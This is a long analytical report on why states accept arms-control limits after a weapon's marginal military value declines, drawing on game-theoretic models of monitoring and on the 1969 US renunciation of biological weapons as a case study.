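# Arms-control agreements reached after a weapon's marginal military value had declined

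## Marginal military value and the question it raises

States accepted several of the best-known arms-control limits when the weapon in question no longer added much to their strength. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal. Washington and Moscow restricted missile defences in 1972, when either side could overwhelm the other's defence by adding warheads. The United States signed a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1996, while it was building a programme to maintain its warheads through simulation and experiment. In 1997 more than a hundred states signed a ban on antipersonnel landmines, when few governments in Europe expected an invasion. All four cases could have the same deflating explanation, which is that states limit weapons they no longer much need.

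Much of the scholarship on weapons law also suggests that states more readily limit weapons of little military value. In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the legal scholar Sean Watts (2015) reviewed the record from poison to nuclear weapons and concluded that effectiveness may matter more than anything else to whether states will accept limits. He suspects that the bans on chemical and biological weapons owe as much to poor performance as to the suffering these weapons cause. He contrasts them with incendiary weapons, which also cause intense suffering but reach dug-in troops in a way that little else can. States have restricted the use of incendiary weapons near civilians while leaving them lawful against soldiers. Lamberth and Scharre write in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control "is most often successful for weapons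 that are not especially valuable". But in a longer report, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) call it oversimplified to suppose that states can never ban a weapon with military value, because governments also weigh how horrible the weapon is and how much they want to keep it out of enemy hands.

Lamberth and Scharre's main illustration compares nuclear with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible, yet states have outlawed chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They attribute this difference to military value, which is a fair explanation for bans. But Washington and Moscow also negotiated a long series of limits on nuclear forces, including SALT I, START and New START, all of which the article lists. If low military value makes limits possible, the most powerful weapon in history should have attracted very few.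 The puzzle mostly disappears when one considers the value of an additional weapon rather than the value of the whole arsenal.

### One more warhead, or all of them

Marginal military value is what one more unit, test or improvement of a weapon adds to a state's military strength, given everything else the state has. If *V*(*n*) is the strength a state gets from *n* units, the marginal value of the next unit is *V*(*n* + 1) − *V*(*n*). The total value is *V*(*n*) − *V*(0), which is what the state would lose by giving up all its units. The two values can differ greatly.

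The State Department's *Editorial Note* on American strategic thinking in the 1960s reproduces estimates by the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office of the damage American retaliation would do to the Soviet Union. One hundred one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. Two hundred would destroy 72 percent. On average, each warhead in the first hundred would therefore destroy 0.59 percent of that capacity, and each in the second hundred 0.13 percent. The returns would shrink sharply beyond two hundred warheads.

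The United States had many more than two hundred weapons. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) said that its alert forces alone carried over 2,200, and that 400 of them would be enough to destroy half of Soviet industry and over a third of the population. His public figure of 400 was more cautious than his analysts' estimate. He nevertheless promised in the same speech that the United States would never let its power to retaliate fall so low that a Soviet first strike, an attack that wipes out the victim's means of retaliation, became even remotely feasible.

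The same gap exists today. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that Russia had perhaps 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile in January 2026. One more would hardly change the damage Russia could do to an enemy's cities, but losing them all would transform its position in the world.

Low marginal value can support either a ceiling or a ban. If one more unit would add little but the arsenal as a whole is very valuable, a state can accept a ceiling but will refuse a ban. It might consider a ban if even the first few units would add little. Debates over whether arms control "only works for useless weapons" often conflate these two situations.

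Returns do not diminish at every scale, either. A missile force too small to survive a surprise attack deters poorly, so the missiles that make it large enough to survive are worth more than the earlier ones. Defence economists knew about this problem at the time. *Increasing returns in military production functions* (1966), a paper for a conference in Chicago, discusses when an analyst has to establish a relevant level of resources before any marginal test makes sense.

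### Agreement and renunciation

Arms control here means agreed or declared limits on developing, testing, producing, holding or using a weapon. It need not reduce weapons, whereas disarmament has reduction as its goal. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), the most widely used definition is the one Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave in 1961. They started from the interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. On this view, arms control is part of military strategy. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, points out that it could even lead states to agree on *more* weapons of some kind if the increase made a crisis less dangerous.

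Larsen also counts declared steps that one state takes alone as arms control. This report uses "renunciation" for a state's decision to give up a weapon by itself, without a treaty. A government may sign a treaty to give up a useful weapon because its rival gives up the same weapon, and the bargain can leave both better off. Renunciation with nothing binding in return is therefore a stronger sign that the government expected to lose little. It is not conclusive, since the government may be trying to save money or quiet critics at home.

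### Three ways a weapon loses marginal value

Accumulating a weapon lowers the value of the next unit, as the warhead figures show, but doesn't reduce the total value of the stockpile. Three other developments can reduce that total, and each depends on something outside the weapon.

A restricted weapon adds little if its owner has another weapon or method that can do the same job. The United States had such a substitute when it gave up biological weapons and kept nuclear ones. Larsen reports that Washington judged chemical and biological weapons unnecessary to its security even if other states still had them. This kind of judgement holds as long as the substitute remains usable and can do everything the old weapon could have done.

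An opponent may also find a countermeasure, a cheap response that cancels the weapon's effect. Missile defence before the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the standard case. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on the budget for fiscal year 1968, recommended missiles that carried several warheads, each able to strike a separate target. Every such missile multiplied the number of objects a defender had to stop. This loss of value depends on relative cost, so missile defence regains its value if interceptors become cheap enough or if the attacker is a small state that cannot afford the countermeasure.

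A weapon can also lose value because war changes and its task loses importance, even if it still works well. The strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) raised this possibility for navies in *Implications for Military Policy*, a few months after Hiroshima. He argued that ships at sea were poor targets for atomic bombs because they could disperse and keep moving. But a country that had lost its cities and factories would have little trade left to protect and no industry to keep a fleet running, so navies might lose their purpose even if they were undamaged. Landmines similarly lost much of their value to European armies after the Cold War, when the invasion they were there to slow no longer seemed likely. The mines still worked as well as before, so their value could return as quickly as the threat.

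### Why value is hard to measure

All this is harder to test because a weapon has no single agreed value. The early history of air power shows how quickly estimates can diverge. In 1899 a conference at The Hague agreed to prohibit the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. A second conference renewed the prohibition in 1907, but, as Watts recounts, France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had been parties to the old declaration, did not ratify the new one. Britain had stayed out in 1899 but favoured renewal in 1907, when flying machines had begun to look like a threat to its naval supremacy. The expected value of the same technology depended on what each state had to gain or protect.

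Services within the same government can also disagree about a weapon's value. Brodie recalls that American admirals denied for years that the aeroplane was a grave menace to the battleship, yet failed to fit their ships with the anti-aircraft guns that might have proved them right. Within about two years of Pearl Harbor, the navy's ordnance chief estimated that the close-in anti-aircraft effectiveness of the older battleships had grown a hundredfold. An air force officer would have judged the battleship very differently in 1941, and both services had budgets to defend. When a historian writes that "the military" thought a weapon useless, it helps to know which service thought so and what it hoped to buy with the money.

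A weapon's present usefulness may differ from its future usefulness. The Hague conference of 1899 also banned projectiles that spread poison gas, when nobody yet knew how useful gas would be. In 1915, hoping to break the deadlock, Germany released chlorine at Ypres from canisters, which the ban technically allowed. Gas did not win the war, and according to Watts, that disappointment helped states agree to a qualified ban soon afterwards. Within about twenty-five years, the perceived value of gas had gone from unknown to possibly decisive to modest. A government that gives up a weapon with little present use may therefore still be giving up something of value if its scientists expect a better version.

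Even a careful calculation of marginal value depends on the target chosen. The Pentagon's figures measured warheads against a target of killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry, and the State Department's note quotes former officials who described that target as a judgement by the Secretary of Defense. An extra warhead is worth more against an opponent's missile silos, or against two nuclear opponents at once. The increases now forecast would be hard to explain by damage to cities alone. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that both Russia and the United States will probably deploy more warheads in the coming years, following the expiry of New START in February 2026, and it reports that American advocates of an increase point to China's new deployments.

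Inferring a weapon's low value from the agreement itself would be the worst mistake, because it would make the claim that states ban useless weapons impossible to disprove. Testing that claim requires evidence from before the signing, such as the weapon's role in war plans, government spending on it, and officials' private communications. Public statements deserve more suspicion. Watts notes that campaigns against particular weapons now publish detailed studies of how little those weapons achieve in battle because this argument persuades governments. The studies may well be right, but the campaigners had a reason to reach that conclusion, just as a military service that owns the weapon has a reason to reach the opposite one.

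### Two questions for the historical record

Did low marginal value make agreement easier? The main rival explanation is that better political relations did. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* that the success or failure of negotiated limits merely reflects how good relations between states are, and that states can agree on limits only when they hardly need them. A weapon's value can easily fall while relations improve, as happened in Europe after the Cold War, and it is then difficult to tell which change led to agreement. Cases in which only one of the two changed are therefore better evidence than cases in which both did.

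An agreement reached after a weapon's marginal military value has declined raises the question of whether restraint lasts if that value rises again. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as successful only if it restrains what states actually do, and they note that some agreements succeed for a time and then collapse when technology or politics changes. They also cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whose account of weapons bans holds that an existing treaty makes later control more likely to succeed, unless new technology has made the weapon more useful. If restraint regularly ends at that point, the agreements did little more than record a temporary lack of interest. Law, habit, stigma or fear of retaliation must be holding back states that would now gain from the weapon if restraint sometimes survives.

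The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation, cites the more than one million antipersonnel mines laid in Ukraine as a sign of how little the landmine ban achieved. However, Russia never joined the ban, so its minefields are evidence of the treaty's limited reach. Evidence on whether restraint lasts has to come from the conduct of states that accepted a limit and later wanted the weapon back.

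The same questions now apply to artificial intelligence, which could be restrained by a compute limit, a cap on the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train or run AI models. Lamberth and Scharre already list restrictions on computing hardware among the possible means of verifying an agreement on military AI. If low marginal value makes limits acceptable, governments might agree to a compute limit most readily at a scaling plateau, a hypothetical state in which more training compute adds little capability. As of December 2026, the marginal value of AI has not been falling, so any case in which states kept to a limit on something they still had reason to want is especially relevant.

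## Why a less useful weapon should be easier to limit

A government that gives up a nearly useless weapon loses little. It also has less to fear from a rival that cheats, because the rival's hidden stock would be nearly useless too. Both points suggest that low value should help arms control. But while a government thinks about its own loss mainly when it decides whether to sign, it has to worry that its rival will be tempted to cheat for as long as the agreement lasts, and the weapon may become more useful during that time.

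### Military value against horror

Scharre and Lamberth distinguish whether states want a limit from whether they can make it work. Whether states want one depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against its "perceived horribleness". A weapon can be horrible in this sense because it causes needless injury, because armies cannot keep it from harming civilians, or because it could upset the political order or push a crisis into war. For example, a bullet that leaves glass in the body causes needless injury, since surgeons struggle to remove glass that X-rays do not show, and the glass adds nothing to the bullet's power to stop a soldier. States have prohibited weapons that leave undetectable fragments, and armies seem to have lost nothing by the ban.

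Military value matters most in this account because states put their own security first. Still, a state may limit a useful weapon to avoid paying for more of it. The states that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 valued their battleships highly, but according to Scharre and Lamberth, a main reason they signed was to avoid a costly race to build more.

Even a limit that everyone wants can fail. States need a clear rule about what they may and may not do, and their forces have to be able to follow it. Scharre and Lamberth think "no gas" worked well partly because it was so simple. Early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombardment broke down once commanders at war discovered how hard they were to obey. States also need some way to tell whether others are complying, and the task is easier if only a few states have to agree.

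This is a useful checklist, but it lists military value and verification separately when each affects how much the other matters. A state can accept poor monitoring if its rival would gain little by cheating, but it will insist on much better monitoring if a hidden weapon could decide a war.

### A model of secret arming

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out this connection formally in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. States arm to get a better settlement of their disputes, but arming is expensive. Coe and Vaynman begin by asking why states rarely agree on the same settlement without arming and share the savings.

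The model has two states with directly opposed preferences about how to settle a dispute. State B can try to build a new weapon, and state A tries to find out whether B is doing so. In each period, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step against it, such as going to war or building up its own forces. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. A may miss a failed attempt, but both states learn of a successful one, and from then on B can demand better terms.

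Under an arms control deal, B promises not to arm and A offers it better terms than it could otherwise expect. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both go back to behaving as they would have done without it. Suppose that A has no inspectors in B's territory and relies on its own spies, satellites and intercepted messages. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

where

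- δ, a number below 1, is the weight that the two states put on the next period relative to the present one;
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period;
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded;
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding the costs of arming and conflict;
- G is B's gain from being armed, compared with what B would get if A caught and punished it;
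- k is the cost to B of one period's attempt.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from secretly arming minus its cost. B has a probability λ of gaining G in the next period, and it pays k now whether or not it gains G.

The left side is B's expected loss. A can offer B a reward of at most S for compliance, because A would do better without the deal if it offered more. B forfeits the reward if its attempt succeeds, since success is visible, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, so the chance of forfeiting it is λ + τ(1 − λ). Even if A could not detect failed attempts, B would still risk losing the reward.

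A substitute or a countermeasure reduces a weapon's marginal military value, which lowers G. A large permitted arsenal also lowers G. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled in nuclear technology. Limiting such a state to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less careful monitoring than limiting it to zero, because cheating would shift the balance of power much more if the state started with none.

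### A worked example

Let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1 and S = 0.3. B's expected loss from cheating is then 0.054 + 0.216τ, and the temptation to cheat is 0.18G − 0.1.

| Gain from being armed (G) | Temptation to cheat | Monitoring that a deal requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.01 | None: arming is not worth its cost even without a deal |
| 0.8 | 0.044 | None: the deal holds unmonitored |
| 1 | 0.08 | Detection of about 12 percent per period |
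| 2 | 0.26 | Detection of about 95 percent per period |

When G is 0.8, B's temptation is 0.044, which is less than the 0.054 B would expect to lose even if A could not detect a failed attempt. When G is 1, the temptation rises to 0.08, and A's monitoring has to make up the difference of 0.026. This requires a detection rate, τ, of 0.026 ÷ 0.216, or about 0.12. Doubling G to 2 raises the required rate almost eightfold.

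These figures hold S and the punishment values fixed for illustration. In the full model, these values depend on what would happen without a deal, and so partly on how useful the weapon is, as the proofs in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix show. The simplification matters most in the top row. If B would not arm anyway, there is no arms race to avoid and S is zero. Coe and Vaynman set this case aside as uninteresting because nobody needs a deal. But governments sign treaties about weapons they have no plans to build, perhaps to bind others or to insure themselves against a change in the weapon's value.

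Such a change can undo a deal that was sound when the parties made it. Suppose two states sign when G is 0.8 and reasonably decide not to monitor each other. A technical advance then raises G to 2. The treaty's wording is the same and neither government has become more hostile, but B now expects to gain 0.26 from a period of secret arming and to lose 0.054. Even with 12 percent detection, which is enough when G is 1, B's expected loss would be only 0.08, so monitoring that suffices while a weapon has little value can fail when its value rises.

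A weapon that becomes quicker or cheaper to build can put the same strain on an agreement as one that becomes more powerful. Suppose that G stays at 0.8 but better technology doubles λ, B's chance of success in a period, to 0.4. The deal that needed no monitoring now needs detection of about 49 percent. If λ instead stays at 0.2 but the cost of arming halves to 0.05, the deal needs detection of about 19 percent.

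Some of the model's assumptions also favor the monitoring state. In the model, both sides know how much the weapon is worth, but in reality B's scientists may learn of a breakthrough long before A does. The model also assumes that A's monitoring never produces a false alarm. Real monitoring does, and Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, explains that governments may therefore want strong evidence before they retaliate, because punishing an innocent party could set off a spiral of retaliation. The higher they set that standard, the more real violations will go unpunished.

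A detected violation does not necessarily end an agreement either. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Soviet violations ended neither the ABM Treaty nor SALT II, a 1979 agreement on strategic weapons. They see this as a point in favour of arms control, since an agreement can still be worth having after one party has broken part of it. But a state that expects its violations to be tolerated has less to lose by cheating than S suggests.

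### When inspection gives away secrets

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in, reporting its activities or allowing flights over its territory. Coe and Vaynman show that if this openness reveals nothing else of military use, a deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

Surprisingly, states can agree to limit even a very powerful weapon if monitoring is good enough. If states A and B agree not to arm and monitoring is perfect, A learns at once when B starts to arm. A may respond slowly and badly, but it would have done no better without the deal. The deal therefore leaves A no weaker, and both states save the cost of competing while it lasts. Because B also prefers the deal to competing, monitoring need not be perfect.

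A weapon's high value need not prevent agreement if A can detect cheating quickly compared with the time B needs to arm. In the worked example, even certain detection cannot hold the deal together if G rises above about 2.06, because a λ of 0.2 gives B one chance in five of finishing the weapon before A can react. Coe and Vaynman assume much shorter periods, in which little arming can happen. Making each period a tenth as long changes the numbers to roughly λ = 0.02, k = 0.01 and δ = 0.99. A G of 2 then requires about an 8 percent chance of detection in each period. Even a G of 10, the value of everything in dispute between the two states, requires only about 63 percent.

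The main difficulty is that inspections able to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base, or how poorly equipped its troops are. State A has to see enough to trust that state B is complying, but if A learns too much, it may prefer to exploit its knowledge by attacking or building up its forces. B expects this, so it will keep the inspectors out. A deal requires a level of openness that satisfies both states, and there may not be one.

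When the weapon is worth more, it is harder to find a level of openness that both sides can accept. A needs more openness because B is more tempted to cheat. But B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, and it will demand more to give up that option when being armed is worth more. This leaves less of the surplus to reward A for not exploiting what it has learned. With λ at 0.2 and other values fixed, each one-unit rise in the value to B of being armed lowers by 0.2 the largest advantage A could hold from inspections without the deal collapsing. B can therefore safely accept only less intrusive inspections.

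The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the weapon. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Turning the material into weapons is a small, quick job that could be done at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases. Warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power because a foreign intelligence service can see warships and tell them apart from civilian ships.

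How much inspections reveal also depends on the state. A country with a free press, whose relevant factories belong to civilian firms, reveals little by opening them, while a secretive government that makes the same product in military plants may expose its corruption or internal divisions as well as its weapons. Egel and Vaynman add that these conditions can change. Satellite surveillance allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to make some agreements without inspections in the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership decided it needed less secrecy.

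Coe and Vaynman trace the trade-off through interwar disarmament, the Cold War and the weapons inspections in Iraq. The trade-off makes the idea that states can limit only useless weapons more precise. An agreement needs less monitoring when the weapon has little value. Low value matters most for weapons that rivals cannot easily watch from outside or safely inspect, and much less for weapons that are large, slow to build and visible from space.

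### Gray's paradox

All of this assumes that hostile states might want a deal, which Gray doubted. He described an "Arms Control Paradox" in which states have less interest in limits the more strongly they are motivated to fight each other. He therefore claimed that states can agree on limits only when they hardly need them.

Gray was just as sceptical about keeping weapons out of hostile hands. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), he recalled that the emperor Marcian had forbidden arms exports to the barbarians in 455. Gray supposed that the ban merely inconvenienced the Huns, and he expected the modern treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to do no more. He was concerned with why communities wanted arms, and he thought a treaty on the arms themselves left those motives unchanged.

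The argument still has defenders. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) writes that Russia and China are building up their militaries to overturn the American-led order and will therefore accept no meaningful limit on those build-ups. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American research institute that published his essay, has since restated the view that hostile political goals, rather than agreements, drive these countries' armaments. Neither gives much weight to how useful a particular weapon is. If they are right, a decline in a weapon's marginal value should do little to make it easier to limit while the parties remain enemies.

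But states with opposed aims can still reach an agreement. The two states in Coe and Vaynman's model have completely opposed aims, yet both gain from a deal because competition is costly for each of them. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Johnson made a similar point to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson warned that if both countries enlarged their strategic forces they would incur "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". This argument from low marginal value did not depend on friendship between the two countries.

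In the model, hostility makes agreement harder in two ways. An enemy gains more from a new weapon if it expects to fight or threaten with it, so G is higher. Inspections are also more dangerous if the inspecting state may attack. But a greater danger of war also gives both sides more to save by avoiding war, which raises S. The overall effect could go either way, so Gray's "never" is too strong.

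The historical replies to Gray are less decisive than they look. Egel and Vaynman's main example of an agreement from a tense period is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. As Perkovich recounts, the Reagan administration proposed in November 1981 to reduce these missiles to zero. Moscow accepted only six years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, which fits Gray's view rather well. Perkovich replies that restraint can improve political relations as well as follow from them. If so, we can't tell which produced the other just because agreements and good relations tend to occur together. Gray seems right about the tendency, but his paradox leaves open whether hostile states find a weapon of low value easier to limit than one of high value.

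### Treaties that require little

A more awkward objection concerns what compliance can prove. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally keep their treaties even with little enforcement. They attributed most violations to vague wording, lack of administrative capacity or changes beyond governments' control, and thought better management would do more good than threats of punishment.

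Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but argue that this may show only that the treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in her district have lost three-quarters of theirs and make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a neighbouring district. She has forgotten that an orchestra short of rehearsals can choose easier music. States choose their treaties too, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Because of this selection effect, the agreements they sign are mostly ones they would find easy to keep.

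Downs and colleagues define a treaty's "depth" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Some famous arms agreements are shallow by this measure. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Compliance with such limits is weak evidence that a state would give up anything it wanted.

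Deeper agreements increase the temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that agree to cut tariffs from 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to retaliate forever can protect a cut of only about 37 percent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the cuts deepen. The logic resembles Coe and Vaynman's, with stronger punishment in place of better monitoring.

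Downs offers some statistical support for the link, reporting a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of fifty environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement provisions. Arms control may not follow the same pattern. Thirty-five of the fifty agreements had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Downs calls his measure of depth "admittedly crude". It is based on how much behaviour changed after an agreement was made, so a treaty could count as deep partly because its enforcement had worked, or because something unrelated had changed. The correlation is good evidence that demanding environmental treaties tend to have stronger enforcement provisions, but it cannot show how an arms treaty without such provisions would fare.

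In one respect, the selection effect supports the idea that low marginal value makes agreement easier. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that states can cooperate deeply with little enforcement when circumstances, such as changes in technology or relative prices, reduce their incentive to defect. A weapon's loss of military value is one such change. Conversely, Downs and colleagues suggest that the regime against nuclear proliferation was weakening in the 1990s because nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper.

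A decline in a weapon's value weakens claims about what a treaty achieved, because even large reductions can be shallow if the state would have made them anyway. Downs and colleagues raise this doubt about the START agreement, which cut warheads by about 40 percent, and about other deep-looking agreements from the end of the Cold War. Testing it would require comparing the cuts with what the Soviet Union would have built otherwise, but the political system that would have built it no longer existed. Similarly, when a treaty follows a fall in a weapon's value, counting the weapons destroyed cannot separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of the fall.

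A treaty's depth can change after it is signed. Downs and colleagues usually measure depth against the situation at the time of signature, so their measure misses such changes. A ban on a weapon that nobody wants is shallow. If the weapon becomes valuable twenty years later, the same ban requires a real sacrifice, but its monitoring and penalties may still be those that suited a shallow agreement.

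Governments may foresee that a weapon they limit could become more valuable, and prepare for it. Downs explains the weak penalties in the old world trade agreement, the GATT, by politicians' uncertainty about their own future interests. They wanted free trade most of the time but knew that a severe recession might make protection irresistible, so they accepted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to bear in an emergency. A withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave a treaty lawfully after giving notice, offers similar freedom in arms control. It makes a state more willing to limit a weapon whose future value it cannot predict, but also makes the limit easier to abandon when that value rises. Perkovich observes that a party whose position has worsened since it signed will become interested in cheating or withdrawing, and suggests that the parties may have to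 adjust the balance of forces if they want the limits to survive.

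## Biological weapons, 1969 to 1975: nuclear weapons made them redundant

The United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969 without requiring any other state to do the same. The decision is well documented. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints declassified minutes and memoranda in which officials discussed the weapons' value before President Nixon decided.

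### The review of 1969

American work on biological weapons began in 1942. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes a complex run by the Army's Chemical Corps, with a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air test site at Dugway in Utah. The Army also had a factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas. By the late 1960s it had turned seven germs and toxins into weapons and made them in large volumes, Jonathan Tucker writes in *Biological warfare*, his review of a popular history of the programme for Issues in Science and Technology. But General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, measured the stockpile in pounds, not tons, and the Chiefs' representative, Admiral Frank Vannoy, said it held no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents.

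Political pressure led to the review that ended the programme. In 1968 a nerve gas test at Dugway went wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, recounts that congressional hearings on the transport and testing of chemical weapons followed in the spring of 1969. By August the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted to cut the entire $16 million requested for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, had already told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, on 30 April that he was worried about the programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture", and had asked for an immediate National Security Council review.

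Kissinger agreed, and on 28 May he issued *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, directing the agencies to examine the foreign threat, the circumstances in which chemical and biological weapons might be useful, and the American position on arms control. That autumn his staff reported in the *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* (Office of the Historian) that the country had no coherent policy on either kind of weapon.

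The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger had to move the deadline from 5 September to 5 October, according to documents in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Pentagon then produced two contradictory papers. The Defense Department's summary report of 8 October recommended destroying the old stocks of mustard gas and making no more lethal chemicals until a safer design was ready. Nine days later, Wheeler sent Laird the Joint Chiefs' recommendations. The Chiefs opposed any promise not to use chemical or biological weapons first and wanted vigorous research to keep both kinds available for attack as well as defence. Laird's staff, meanwhile, advised him to give up offensive biological weapons altogether.

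### What nuclear weapons left for germs to do

On 30 October Kissinger chaired a meeting of the council's Review Group, which prepared questions for the president. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, said that commanders would rarely choose biological weapons, because victims take time to fall ill and nobody could predict how severely. The weapons looked least useful for retaliation, because a country under biological attack would have to notice the attack, deliver its own, and then wait for the enemy to become sick. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, later told the full council that incubation would take about two weeks and retaliation about another two. He added that scientists were unsure how the diseases would spread.

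Kissinger then asked why the United States would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones, a question that would have been hard to answer even for a faster weapon. Ronald Spiers of the State Department, who led the interagency study, could imagine using biological weapons first, almost as a strategic weapon, but only in circumstances in which he thought the United States would also be using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that the choice would depend on how much destruction the government wanted. He also warned that a strict agreement on nuclear arms could leave the United States with nothing to match a strong Soviet biological force. His point about substitutes was shrewd, because the United States was about to begin talks with the Soviet Union on limiting nuclear arsenals.

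Mauroni thinks that the existence of nuclear weapons is a popular but insufficient explanation for the decision. He asks whether a president without biological weapons would automatically escalate to nuclear war if an enemy used germs against American troops. Wheeler raised the same problem at the council meeting on 18 November, saying that without biological weapons the United States would have to answer with a massive conventional attack or a nuclear one. Mauroni has found a gap in nuclear deterrence, but biological weapons were a poor way to fill it because they might take effect only after the battle was over. DuBridge preferred to respond with chemical weapons, a second substitute for biological ones, which would act at once.

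The Joint Chiefs had a better argument in the program's low cost. Wheeler put spending on agents and delivery systems at $7 million a year. That kept the plant at Pine Bluff ready to start production within 30 days, whereas reactivating it after a closure would take two to three years. If being ready two years sooner in a biological war were worth a billion dollars, the spending would be justified as long as the chance of such a war exceeded 0.7 percent a year. The chiefs could defend the spending on the grounds that nobody could rule out needing the weapons, without claiming that the weapons were good.

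Their opponents could reply that most of the hedge would survive. Every agency wanted to continue defensive research, partly to guard against technological surprise. Richard Pedersen of the State Department also asked whether drug factories could make the agents in wartime. Vannoy first said they could not, because the work required special controls and packaging. He then conceded that converting the factories might shorten the delay, though he thought the means of delivery would be as hard to produce as the germs. The hedge therefore gave the government a head start of uncertain length in a kind of war for which it had other weapons.

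Every agency except the Joint Chiefs recommended defensive research only. At the council meeting, Wheeler made the case for keeping the stockpile, but then came close to conceding the point. He said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like to see a minimal research programme directed at defence. He may have been saving his influence for the chemical arsenal, but he would hardly have made so little effort to keep biological weapons if he had thought them vital.

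On 25 November, Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence. The classified order allowed researchers to study offensive uses where they needed to know what to defend against. In his spoken remarks that day, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon presented the decisions as major initiatives in disarmament.

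### A weapon that could threaten a city

In his written statement, Nixon gave different reasons from the ones his officials had discussed most. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He did not mention that nuclear weapons had left biological weapons with little military use.

In his Issues in Science and Technology review, Tucker calls these reasons demonstrably false. The agents in the American arsenal did not spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. The Army had also tested them on a large scale. In trials over the Pacific in 1964, aircraft released clouds of infectious bacteria upwind of caged monkeys, and in the largest trial the cloud travelled more than 60 miles before it became harmless. Tucker concludes that an attack on the population of a whole city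 was feasible.

This is hard to reconcile with the science advisers' doubts, but the two assessments partly concerned different uses. McRae complained that he had little data on how far an agent would disable defending troops in an invasion of an island. Tests on monkeys could show how far a cloud would carry, but not how many soldiers would be too ill to fight on the third day. Such precision mattered much less for attacks on civilians. Vannoy told the Review Group that biological weapons would be highly effective against a civilian population, and when Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire them before nuclear weapons, everyone agreed that they could.

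The review found that biological weapons had little value to the United States, a nuclear power that already had many ways to destroy a city. A government without nuclear weapons had no other way to destroy one, so its first biological weapons might have transformed its position.

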